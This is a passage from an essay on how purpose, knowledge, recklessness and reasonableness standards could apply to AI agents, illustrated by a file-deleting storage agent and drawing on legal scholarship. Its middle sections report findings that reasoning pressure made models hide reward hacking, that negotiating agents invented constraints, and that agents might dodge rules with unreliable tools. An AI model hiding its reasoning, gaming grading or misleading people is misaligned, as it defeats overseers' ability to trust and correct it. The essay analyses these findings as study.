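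Developers face the guidance problem too, since they can't fix overconfidence that they haven't noticed. But they can look for it by comparing an agent's credences with the outcomes of thousands of deletions, whereas Sam had only one chance to judge what was round the curve.

### Working for AI companies

Nobody can retrain a person like this, so a dispute about human conduct is a harder test for the rational-credence reading. *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (not the legal scholar), discusses a dispute over whether people may support AI companies. Some people who worry about AI want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race to build it, while others want to pause or ban the research. Alexander reports that each side is a little nervous that the other is breaking a "deontological bar", meaning a moral constraint. Someone had illustrated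 the worry with an online poll about whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you expected to be only 90% as brutal as your average colleague.

Scott Alexander's explanation of why we need such constraints supports basing them on evidence rather than belief. Suppose somebody is convinced that assassinating an elected leader would do good. He is probably wrong. Even if he is right, far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are, so the only stable arrangement is for all of them to hold back. A rule meant to restrain all of them can't make an exception for people who feel sure.

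The parallel with AI companies is imperfect, because the assassin knows he is killing somebody and is merely confident of the benefits, whereas a supporter of an AI company may sincerely doubt that any great harm will occur. But if the constraint exists to restrain people who misjudge consequences, it is strange to let their misjudgment determine whether it applies.

He tentatively accepts a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that you would be cooperating while your enemy takes advantage. The rule lets Ukraine keep its army, but doesn't let him spread misinformation on his blog just because other bloggers do. He concludes that neither side is currently breaking its constraint. But he notices that part of his reasoning about AI companies would also justify taking the guard's job.

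*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, the forum post that defends the actual-credence reading, is TFD's reply to this essay. TFD thinks that for the constraint to apply, supporters must believe the companies are likely to do great harm but need not believe that their support is forbidden. In the comments, TFD compares this with a rule that guests shouldn't intentionally destroy their host's things, which a guest who drops a glass by accident doesn't violate. Another commenter objects that such qualifications would ruin a rule like "thou shalt not kill", because its brevity helps a community to coordinate. TFD replies that people already take that rule to mean murder, since they drive cars and don't regard this as killing.

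These examples show that some constraints depend on a person's aims, as purpose does in criminal law, but not that all constraints do. A host could also reasonably object to a guest who juggles the glasses, even if the guest is sure he won't drop one. And in TFD's discussion of AI companies, the test is whether the supporter believes there is a relatively high chance of great harm, which is closer to recklessness than to purpose.

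Joe Carlsmith seems to meet that test. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a grant-making organisation to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in this. He also thinks the only viable justification for developing superintelligence now is that somebody else may do it anyway. Yet he believes that Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, and that some people can rightly work at AI companies even if the companies are not good for the world on balance.

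So it matters what a supporter's credence is about, as well as whose credence counts. Carlsmith has a high credence that companies like Anthropic will cause a catastrophe, but not that his own work will make one more likely. The camp guard, by contrast, knows that he himself will brutalise people, even if his being there makes the camp slightly less brutal. Critics could answer that helping to build a dangerous technology is already a harmful act. Under a standard modelled on recklessness, Carlsmith's view that the risk is worth taking would not settle the matter, because others would have to judge whether taking it was justified.

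His case also illustrates the reviewer's worry about self-serving beliefs. A commenter asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic, since he could lose a great deal of money if he concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. An Anthropic employee wrote that owning shares hardly affected his own decisions, and somebody replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. If shares lowered an employee's credence in disaster, that alone could stop a constraint based on *c* from applying to him, but not one based on *r*.

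TFD is right that critics should argue with supporters about the risk before accusing them. Informed people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and a critic can rarely tell whether a supporter has ignored the evidence or honestly weighed it differently. These are good reasons to be slow to blame supporters, but they don't make the support permissible if the evidence is against it.

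## Finding purpose, knowledge and awareness in an automated agent

The storage examples specified each agent's credences. To apply a rule about purpose, knowledge or recklessness to a real agent, someone has to find out what the agent was aiming at and how likely it thought the harm was. The agent also has to be the kind of system that has aims and estimates.

### What the awareness-based grades need

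An AI system may not have to be conscious to have intentions or beliefs. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey human laws, many of which mention mental states. They argue that many of these states are functional, meaning that they are defined by what they do, not how they feel. An intention, for example, is largely a plan or disposition to further some end and avoid whatever would frustrate it.

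*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists ten requirements. The most important are that the system chooses between actions, predicts their results with its own model of the world, estimates how likely each result is, and prefers some outcomes to others. Some capable programs don't meet them, such as game-playing programs that learn which moves earn rewards without explicitly predicting what a move will lead to. A storage program of this kind could learn to leave alone any folders with people's names on them, because it had lost points for deleting them. It would protect the stranger's work without any estimate that we could call *c*.

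Recklessness requires the most of a system. Purpose requires an aim, and knowledge requires a state close to certainty, but a recklessness threshold of 0.10 only makes sense if the system's states differ consistently between a risk of, say, 0.02 and one of 0.30.

### Asking the agent and watching it

The simplest way to measure *c* is to ask the system. This works only if its answers are consistent, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) found that models' answers sometimes aren't. The study asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% among production models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned before answering. The paper offers preliminary evidence that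 the models leaned towards yes or no and then justified that answer.

If a storage agent said that a folder was probably safe to delete but, when asked separately, said that deleting it would probably destroy somebody's work, no single credence would fit both answers. The low rates for the better models suggest that such contradictions were already rare in early 2025 for simple comparisons, though the question of who owns a folder can be much vaguer.

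Consistent answers can still be wrong, so developers would also want to compare them with outcomes. If an agent estimates a 2% chance that each of a set of folders matters, and 40% of them do, it may have been overconfident and believed the 2%, or it may have reported a lower number than the one it acted on. A calibration check can't show which of these happened.

The agent's behavior is a useful second source of evidence. Suppose again that deleting a folder has a value of 1, losing somebody's only copy has a value of −10, and checking whose folder it is has a value of −0.30. An agent with these values should delete without checking only if its credence *c* is below about 0.03. So if it deletes without checking, its *c* is presumably very low.

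This inference assumes that the agent gives the stranger's loss the same weight as the rule does. Suppose another agent has a *c* of 0.30 but counts the loss as only 1. Deleting immediately is then worth 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and checking first is worth 0.70 minus the effort of checking, so the agent never checks and behaves exactly like one that is certain the folder is safe. Its developers might tell the two apart by presenting the same evidence about a folder that it does value, perhaps its operator's. If it now checks, it had probably noticed the risk to the stranger's folder too.

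### Ashton's definitions

Ashton bases definitions of intent for algorithms on English and American criminal law rather than psychology. Direct intent roughly corresponds to purpose in the American Law Institute's Code, and oblique intent to knowledge.

| Kind of intent | An agent intends a result if |
|---|---|
| Direct | It could have acted otherwise, it can observe or infer the result, it foresees that its act can cause the result, and either it aims at the result or it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause it |
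| Means-end | It directly intends some further result, its act causes this one, and this one is necessary for the further result |
| Oblique | It intends some other result, and it is almost certain that this one will follow from the act, or from the act and the other result together |

All three definitions use the agent's own estimates, so they depend on *c* and not *r*. Direct intent also requires no minimum probability, which matches the Code's treatment of the gunman who expects to miss. Means-end intent counts as direct intent. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

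Now take the well-calibrated storage agent, which has a *c* of 0.40 and deletes the folder:

1. It aims to free disk space, so it directly intends that result. It does not aim to destroy a stranger's work.
2. Wiping the folder is a necessary step towards freeing the space, so it intends to wipe the folder. But it would free just as much space if the files were junk. Destroying somebody's only copy is therefore not a necessary step, and the agent has no means-end intent to do that.
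3. It would obliquely intend the loss only if it were almost certain of it, and 0.40 is far from certain.

So the agent intends to wipe the files but not to destroy somebody's only copy, although here the two may be the same event. The verdict can depend on how whoever applies the definitions chooses to describe the result.

The last part of the definition of direct intent creates a bigger difficulty. The agent could have left the folder alone, which it would have thought less likely to cause a loss, and that satisfies the definition even if the agent did not aim to cause one. The well-calibrated agent therefore directly intends the loss after all, and so do the other two, including the one with a *c* of 0.02.

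Ashton defends this clause as a reflection of what courts do when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. Someone who knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny intending harm. But the example is persuasive because the harm is so likely, and the clause doesn't mention likelihood. Read literally, it treats every foreseen risk as an intended harm if there was a safer alternative, however good the reasons for taking the risk. Ashton recognises part of the problem, warning that a car that always minimised bad outcomes might never leave the garage. A constraint would work better if it kept the explicit aim and dropped this clause.

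The definition of oblique intent, however, improves on the Code. Ashton imagines a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He knows the bomb may not go off, so he isn't practically certain that his act will kill anyone. But if his plan succeeds, the passengers will almost certainly die, and Ashton counts this as oblique intent to kill them. England's Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, used similar wording in 1993.

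Suppose a storage agent is 98% sure that a folder holds the only copy of a stranger's work, but expects its deletion command to work only 30% of the time. Its credence that the command will destroy the work is 0.98 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A rule against knowingly destroying someone's work, with a credence of 0.95 as the threshold for knowledge, would allow the command. If the rule instead uses the probability of loss given that the command works, which is 0.98, it forbids the command. Without this change, an agent could get around the rule by using unreliable tools.

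A further definition, ulterior intent, covers future acts. An agent has ulterior intent if it foresees a situation in which it would intend some result, and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. Testing for this is practical once a system has stopped learning, because developers can put it on a simulated server with a folder that plainly holds somebody's only copy of their files and see what it does. A result counts as intended only if the agent had an alternative, so Ashton also worries that an agent might narrow its future choices until only one is left. For example, a storage agent might fill the disk until it has to delete something.

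Ashton expects that investigators with access to an algorithm can read its estimates directly. That is realistic for a planning program that stores a probability for each outcome. Agents built on language models don't store such probabilities, so investigators have to infer their aims and probability estimates from other evidence.

### What somebody told the agent

O'Keefe and colleagues would choose whichever method of attributing mental states best protects people, whatever the truth about machine minds. One rule they suggest is that an AI system "knows" any information it received while running. The rule might also cover information from fine-tuning (a later stage of training on more specific material) or facts that appear often in the original training data.

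The overconfident and well-calibrated agents are a good test of this rule because they read the same files and logs. Under the rule, both know that the files carry a stranger's name and that the logs show no backup, yet one has a *c* of 0.02 and the other 0.40. The rule shows what evidence an agent had, but not what the agent concluded from it. Johnson's method of calculating a risk starts from that evidence, so the rule is more useful for finding *r* than *c*.

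The rule can also attribute too much knowledge. If the owner's name appears on one line of a log half a million lines long, an agent that loaded the log counts as knowing the name, even if the line had no effect on anything it did. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the rule to one in corporate law, under which a company has legal notice of whatever is in its own records. The corporate rule gives companies a reason to organise their records, but it describes awareness poorly. The rule for agents also misses deliberate ignorance, because an agent that sets its search to skip the log never receives the name and so doesn't count as knowing it.

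Instructions are better evidence of purpose. If an operator tells an agent to destroy a rival's work and the agent deletes the folder containing that work, we need little else to infer the agent's purpose. The agent's training methods matter too, because they are meant to give it lasting dispositions. But an agent can also form a purpose while working, as a step towards something the operator did ask for.

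*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, describes two experiments relevant to this. In one, an AI agent had to build a working server program while the researchers' test environment produced missing files, permission errors and other failures. Over 50 trials, the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective. It did best when all the types of failure occurred together, apparently because it then had to abandon its approach and start over.

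In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, with broad goals, no script and no instruction to mislead each other. They made up budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

Together, the two experiments suggest that instructions are a good guide to an agent's final aim but not to the means it uses. The evidence is fairly thin, since each experiment covers one kind of task, and an AI coding agent designed, ran and provisionally evaluated both with little human steering. It is also unclear whether the negotiators were lying. An agent whose instructions mention no budget ceiling might invent one knowing it is false, or might fill a gap with something plausible.

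### What the agent wrote

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why. If an agent writes that deleting a folder will destroy somebody's thesis, and then deletes it, this is good evidence that it knew. O'Keefe and colleagues are more cautious about concluding that an agent was unaware of a risk because it didn't mention it, since an agent may be aware of a risk and not write it down. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) also addresses the gap between what models write and how they reach their answers.

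Training can widen that gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model games the grading instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

| | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
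| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs of hacking fairly measure how much hacking there was, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Openly mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80, much less than the 61% fall in vocabulary would suggest.

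It was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The model may have stopped noticing its shortcuts, or it may have noticed them and stopped writing about them. A reviewer who judged awareness by reading the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more innocent when it was cheating more.

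This is a serious problem for constraints based on *c*. Developers who penalise an agent for deleting folders it describes as risky may only teach it to stop describing them that way. Its descriptions would then be weaker evidence of what it believes, just as a defendant's diary would be weaker evidence if he had written it for the court.

The same figures are more encouraging for the start of the run, when the reasoning mentioned nearly nine in ten hacks, so the model often registered what it was doing. Registering a hack falls short of recognising that it is wrong, but the grades of fault generally don't require that recognition. As Ashton notes, ignorance of the law is no excuse, and a person who knows the relevant facts can act knowingly without knowing that the act is a crime.

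How far investigators can trust written reasoning also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, which makes deliberate concealment harder. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's. Some reasoning may also never appear in writing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) passes on a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of steps.

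### Looking inside

Developers can read the numbers inside a model, but often can't say what they represent. Interpretability research tries to connect those numbers with ideas that people understand. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that these techniques will eventually reveal whether a model foresaw a consequence, and whether it treated that consequence as a reason to act. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who has proposed a "thought logging" system that would record a model's beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities over time. If it worked, it would give us *c* directly.

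A belief would be hard to distinguish from the evidence for it. Suppose researchers train a detector on a model's internal states while the model looks at folders that do or don't belong to strangers. The detector might learn to detect whether the model has seen a stranger's name, just as the brain-scan classifier in the briefcase experiment may have picked up on the number of briefcases in the picture. It would then report that the overconfident agent has a high credence that the folder belongs to a stranger, even though the agent saw the name and dismissed it.

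That agent is also useful for testing the detector. The overconfident and well-calibrated agents have the same evidence, so the detector should give different readings for them if it tracks belief and the same reading if it tracks evidence. The researchers could then alter the internal state that the detector reads and see whether the agent leaves the folder alone. If the agent still deletes the folder, that state probably isn't the credence that guides its actions.

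### Judging everything together

No single source of evidence is good enough, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest combining several. They borrow from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who proposed a similar method for companies. Each side presents the circumstances of what the company did, and the judge or jury treats the company as a single entity and infers the mental state they think most likely. For an AI agent, the evidence could include its instructions, its usual behaviour, conduct its operators had tolerated, its reasoning and any scientific findings about its internal states.

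This is sensible, since courts already infer human mental states from mixed evidence. But people have trouble telling knowledge from recklessness even when a story states what a person was thinking, and although they readily call robots reckless, that doesn't make their judgments accurate. Erin Sheley, another legal scholar, objects that jurors' intuitions about human minds aren't reliable for judging companies, and the objection applies at least as well to AI systems.

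O'Keefe and colleagues would also have the jury decide whether the agent had an "objectively unreasonable attitude" towards the law and other people's rights. This test differs from the awareness-based grades because an agent that sincerely but carelessly dismissed a stranger's name might have an unreasonable attitude without being aware of any substantial risk. It is closer to Simons's concern with indifference, and a jury could apply it without settling on a value for *c*.

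Investigators can often restore an AI agent to the state it was in and run it again with one fact changed, which no court can do with a company or a person. Ashton describes an approach by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner in which, roughly, an agent intends the outcomes whose removal would change its choice. If the storage agent still deletes the folder when it contains only junk, destroying the stranger's work was not its aim. If it leaves that folder alone, destroying the work probably was its aim. This is a good test of purpose, but not of knowledge. The insurance bomber would plant his bomb on an empty plane too, although he knows that the passengers on a full one will die.

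Gervais and Nay note that courts can attribute a mental state to a company by adding together what several employees knew. This raises the question of whether to combine the beliefs of AI agents that work as a team. Suppose one agent works out who owns each folder, another looks for backups and a third does the deleting. The first has a credence of 0.8 that a folder belongs to a stranger. The second has a credence of 0.5 that, if the folder does belong to a stranger, no other copy exists. Neither passes this on, and the third deletes the folders on its list.

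Pooling what the agents know gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 that deleting the folder will destroy a stranger's only copy. But no agent in the team has that credence, so 0.40 is an *r* for the team's combined evidence. Treating it as awareness would be a fiction, but it might be useful because it would give developers a reason to make their agents share what they find.

### Recklessness in whoever deploys the agent

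Gervais and Nay think criminal courts should not look for guilt in an AI system. They accept that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some purposes, such as deciding whether a company is bound by a contract its AI agent negotiated. They think criminal punishment is different because it presupposes someone we can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way, and AI systems don't qualify.

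Gervais and Nay would apply recklessness to the decision to deploy the system. Developers, and often the businesses that use their products, know that these systems can behave unpredictably. Someone who releases a powerful system into finance or healthcare without adequate safeguards may consciously disregard a substantial risk, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. Evidence such as the persistence experiment makes it harder for them to claim ignorance. Gervais and Nay also suggest offences that punish people for deploying a system that creates an unjustifiable risk, even before any harm occurs, but they want criminal law to remain a backstop to civil liability and regulation.

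This is a convincing account of whom to punish, and it conflicts less with *Law-Following AI* than it might seem to. *Law-Following AI* argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, and that the people behind the agents must stay accountable. Whether or not a storage agent could sensibly be put on trial, it still needs a rule about which folders to delete, and recklessness at deployment provides a rule only for the developer.

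Knowing that AI agents are unpredictable is also different from being aware of a particular kind of risk. A business can't learn from the persistence experiment how often its storage agent will destroy somebody's work. A general awareness of danger may not be enough, as with the driver who runs a red light without noticing a pedestrian.

Testing the agent would close much of this gap. Suppose a business tests the overconfident agent and finds that about 40% of the folders it rates at 0.02 are somebody's only copy. If the business then releases the agent without safeguards, it is aware of a 0.40 risk each time the agent deletes such a folder. With a threshold of 0.10, the business is reckless, but the agent is not, because its own estimate of the risk is only 0.02.

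A business that prefers not to test may hope to avoid that awareness. Gervais and Nay answer that courts could apply wilful blindness when someone deliberately avoids investigating. The test in *Global-Tech* wouldn't cover a business with only a vague suspicion, but ordinary recklessness covers more cases. Suppose the business thinks it equally likely that the agent's 2% estimates are right and that the true figure is 40%. Its credence is then 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.21 per deletion, which is above 0.10, so there is no need to rely on wilful blindness.

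But a business that trusts the agent's estimates also has a credence of 0.02. It hasn't consciously disregarded a substantial risk either, so applying the recklessness test to the business instead of the agent still leaves the stranger's folder unprotected.

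## Holding automated agents to a reasonableness standard

When neither a business nor its agent recognises a risk, a court could still protect the stranger's folder by asking how a reasonable business or agent would have behaved. Ayres and Balkin (2024) defend this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards and hold the people behind those systems responsible for meeting them.

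### What mental-state rules are for

Much of criminal law and parts of speech and copyright law make liability depend on what a person intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI systems don't have intentions in the way people do, so companies might avoid liability under these laws by using AI systems instead of employees. They think this switch should not lower anyone's duty of care.

Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the reasons for mental-state rules don't extend to today's AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves for fear of a lawsuit. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That rule leaves some harmful falsehoods unpunished, but it lets people join public debates without fearing that an honest mistake will ruin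 them. Justice Kagan gave a similar reason for requiring recklessness in *Counterman*.

The evidence on whether AI systems have intentions is hard to interpret, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer. An agent could have clear aims and definite credences and still have no right to make honest mistakes that harm strangers.

Some laws hold a person liable only if they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness. When an AI system does the same thing, Ayres and Balkin would instead require reasonable care from whoever designs, maintains or deploys it. Where the law already requires at least reasonable care, as it does for professionals who manage other people's money, the standard would stay the same. Ayres and Balkin would also have courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

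The presumption is hard to use in a constraint. Under it, the overconfident storage agent counts as intending to destroy the stranger's work if the loss was foreseeable, just like an agent whose operator told it to destroy a rival's files. A constraint has to distinguish these two agents, because an agent that aims at a harm should stop even when it is very unlikely to succeed.

Requiring reasonable care is more promising. Ayres and Balkin liken a language model that accuses a real person of invented crimes to a defective product. They would require its designers to test it thoroughly, filter its output and keep updating it. By the same reasoning, a careful business would have tested its storage agent on folders whose contents it knew, and a business that skipped this test could be liable even if it sincerely trusted the agent.

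But the people behind the system do have liberty to protect. Ayres and Balkin want users to check a language model's output before publishing it, and not to spread anything they reasonably should know is false and defamatory. If this applies to claims about public figures, someone who publishes them with a model's help loses protection that someone who wrote them unaided would keep. They defend the duty on the ground that models often make things up, and accept that it could relax as models improve.

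Developers also respond to liability. If they have to pay when their agent makes a harmful deletion but not when it refuses a harmless one, they have a reason to train it to refuse every deletion, and it would then behave like a person afraid of a lawsuit.

According to an article in Harvard's JOLT Digest, a person with a legal duty to oversee an AI system may be unable to do it properly. Operating the system at all then becomes a breach, and the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" for its defects. Someone who has to approve thousands of deletions an hour is in roughly this position. A reasonableness standard is fairer if it applies to whoever could have reduced the risk, which will often be the developer.

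### Offences without a mental element

O'Keefe and colleagues would place duties on the agent as well. They consider what to do if nobody can tell whether an AI agent has the mental state an offence requires. Their example is a minor crime in the Model Penal Code, making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, which requires knowing that the statement is false or misleading or being reckless about whether it is.

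They suggest that an agent could comply by never making a false or misleading statement when trying to obtain somebody's property. This removes the mental element altogether. Alternatively, the law could create a parallel offence, which they call "deceptive business practice*", with the asterisk distinguishing it from the human crime. An agent would commit it by making the false statement in circumstances where a reasonable person "with access to the same information and cognitive capabilities" would have expected the harm. They also raise the possibility of a separate criminal code for AI agents that leaves out some mental elements or replaces them with objective equivalents.

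Suppose an agent selling a used car writes that it has done 40,000 miles, when it has done 140,000. If the owner supplied the false figure and nothing in the agent's files contradicts it, the agent breaks the rule that has no mental element but doesn't commit the asterisked offence. If the files include a service record showing 140,000 miles that the agent overlooked, it probably commits that offence too. A human seller who overlooked the same record, and was unaware of any risk that the figure was wrong, would have neither the knowledge nor the recklessness that the original crime requires.

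Lawmakers have proposed something similar for companies that use AI. Ayres and Balkin mention a bill that US senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would remove the guilty-mind requirement for certain securities violations involving AI and impose strict liability, unless the person had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A narrower California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence, according to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026).

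A rule with no mental element is a fact-relative constraint, and an agent can't reliably follow one when its evidence is misleading. The asterisked offence is a rational-credence rule. We can see this by taking its wording apart:

1. "The same information" keeps the facts the agent had, including any it overlooked, and adds none.
2. "A reasonable person" replaces the agent's conclusion with the one those facts support.
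3. "The same cognitive capabilities" limits the correction to what a reasoner as able as the agent could have worked out.

The result is *r*. It does not depend on the agent's own estimate, *c*, so being too confident or too worried does not change whether the agent breaks the rule.

The word "expect" makes the rule too narrow, because people usually expect something only when they think it more likely than not. A reasonable person who read the logs would put the risk of destroying the stranger's work at 0.40, and so would not expect that harm. To cover such cases, the rule should refer to a reasonable person who would have foreseen a *substantial and unjustifiable risk* of the harm. The rule would then forbid acting when *r* ≥ *t*.

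"Cognitive capabilities" is also ambiguous. If the overconfident agent's habit of misreading folders counts as a capability, the imaginary person has the same habit and reaches the same 0.02, so the rule excuses the agent it is supposed to catch. The rule works better if capabilities mean general resources, such as how much text the agent can read and how well it can combine facts. The standard can then be higher than any human one. A human administrator might reasonably miss one line in a half-million-line log, but an agent that can search the whole log in a second has less of an excuse.

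### A reasonable what?

Someone still has to decide how careful the imaginary reasoner is. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) collects several proposals, most from scholars of accident law.

One option is to hold automated agents to the standard of an ordinary reasonable human. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, supports this because AI systems are entering areas of life where human behaviour has set the norm, and American law already has a way to judge that behaviour. This standard also avoids giving people and machines different rules for the same work. A research summary from the University of Haifa warns of odd results if, for example, the legal test for a wrong diagnosis depends on whether a doctor or an algorithm made it.

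Mihailis Diamantis, whose method for inferring a company's mental state O'Keefe and colleagues borrow, thinks a human standard is too low. In *Reasonable AI* (2025), he points out that AI systems can and should do better than people at many tasks. Karni Chagal-Feferkorn had argued in 2018 that since the law expects more of professionals than of laypeople, and more again of those with special expertise, it might expect still more of an algorithm.

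A comparison with similar AI systems would avoid this problem, but Diamantis thinks there are often too few of them to establish a baseline. Even if there were many, they could all make the same mistake. If every storage agent on the market misread folders in the same way, each would look reasonable compared with the others.

Diamantis proposes to compare an AI system with everyone who does the same thing, human or machine. It would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than their combined rate. Here is how that might work for clearing out old folders, with invented numbers in which people destroy an only copy in 1% of deletions and AI agents in 0.5%:

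| | Deletions by people | Deletions by AI agents | Total losses | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When agents are rare | 90,000 | 10,000 | 900 + 50 = 950 | 0.95% |
| When agents are common | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100 + 450 = 550 | 0.55% |

A new agent with a loss rate of 0.8% would pass in the first period and fail in the second. Diamantis considers this an advantage because the standard becomes stricter as AI improves. He also claims that it provides a baseline even when there are few comparable algorithms, and that it encourages firms to release every algorithm that makes us safer overall and no others.

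The last claim is too strong. An agent with a rate of 0.8% lowers the average in the first period, but it increases losses if it replaces only unusually careful people, who lose one folder in a thousand. Cheap agents may also lead to far more deletions. A million deletions at 0.55% would destroy 5,500 people's work, compared with 950 before.

The combined rate also depends on what we count. Suppose people and the overconfident agent each come across 1,000 folders with a stranger's name and no backup, and 40% of these hold the only copy of someone's work. People delete 50 folders, including 20 only copies, while the agent deletes all 1,000, including 400 only copies. Both have a loss rate of 40% per deletion, so the agent looks no worse than people. Per folder encountered, people's loss rate is 2% and the agent's is 40%. The test therefore has to include the occasions when a careful person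 leaves a folder alone.

Even with the right count, the combined rate, like calibration, describes many decisions taken together. It is a sensible test of whether a developer should release a system, but a poor substitute for *r* in judging a particular deletion.

Chagal-Feferkorn (2021), in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, develops a reasonableness standard for algorithms that allows for differences between human and machine decisions. According to the Institute for Law & AI, she would examine both the system and its developer, and hold the developer to a less demanding standard the more reasonably the system had behaved. That seems right when a system makes a sensible decision on misleading evidence. But it would be too generous to a developer who ignored warnings about the rare failures of a system that usually behaves well.

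For a constraint, I would not choose any kind of average.

An average includes careless people and careless systems, and the stranger needs protection from both. It is better to compare the agent with a careful reasoner that has the same information and general abilities. Larry Alexander would call this imagined reasoner arbitrary, but developers can base it on data, which courts usually can't do. Developers can give the same logs to several systems and check how often folders like this one are somebody's only copy.

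### Language models as judges of reasonableness

An agent that has to behave reasonably needs some grasp of what people consider reasonable. Developers may also want to use language models to review what agents do. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) took an experiment that the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger had run on people and repeated it on language models, to test whether they judge negligence as ordinary people do.

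Jaeger's participants read about four accidents in which somebody had failed to take a precaution. He varied whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. Participants said whether the person was negligent and how confident they were, and Jaeger combined the two answers into a 21-point score. Arbel gave the same stories to seven language models, mostly in the same way but with a new session for each story, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. In half of the trials, the models played one of 99 invented people, each with an age, a background and political views. Arbel collected 5,529 usable responses in all. The table compares Jaeger's participants with the models that were playing these characters.

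| What changed in the story | Rise in negligence score, people | Rise in negligence score, models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, instead of 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost, instead of too expensive | 1.1 (not statistically significant) | 4.41 |

In both groups, judgments depended more on what other people do than on cost, although legal textbooks usually emphasise cost. Six of the seven models showed this pattern, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the exception. But common practice affected the models' judgments about twice as much as people's, and cost affected them about four times as much. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or that Jaeger's study may have been too small to detect a real effect of cost in people. He concludes that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at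 estimating how much each one matters.

The agreement between people and models is slightly worrying if their judgments are used to constrain agents. Common practice is weak evidence of what is safe, and a few developers could set it for millions of agents. If 90% of storage agents skipped the backup check, both people and models would probably be more forgiving of an agent that skipped it, although the risk to the stranger would be just as high. Courts have long resisted letting common practice define reasonable care. Justice Holmes wrote in 1903 that "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence", whether or not people usually comply with it.

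In a broader comparison, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering. They asked each model every question 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts while the rest gave ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers, but the two sets differed significantly in their overall distribution on 23 questions and in their spread on 20. Answers usually varied much less from model to model than from person to person. For the landlord question, most models answered exactly 24 hours, as if the law set a fixed rule.

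The models also tended to favour governments and companies:

| Question | Median answer, people | Median answer, models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

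Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more systematic research.

The participants and models in both studies were mostly judging how much care or risk is acceptable, which affects the threshold *t*. Neither study tested whether models can estimate *r*. A model that favors companies might set *t* too high when a company's agent deletes a stranger's work, even if it interprets the evidence perfectly. Developers could avoid this by setting *t* themselves and using models only to estimate the risk. The models' uniformity is harder to deal with, because a second model that resembles the first may approve its mistakes.

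### Three wordings of one constraint

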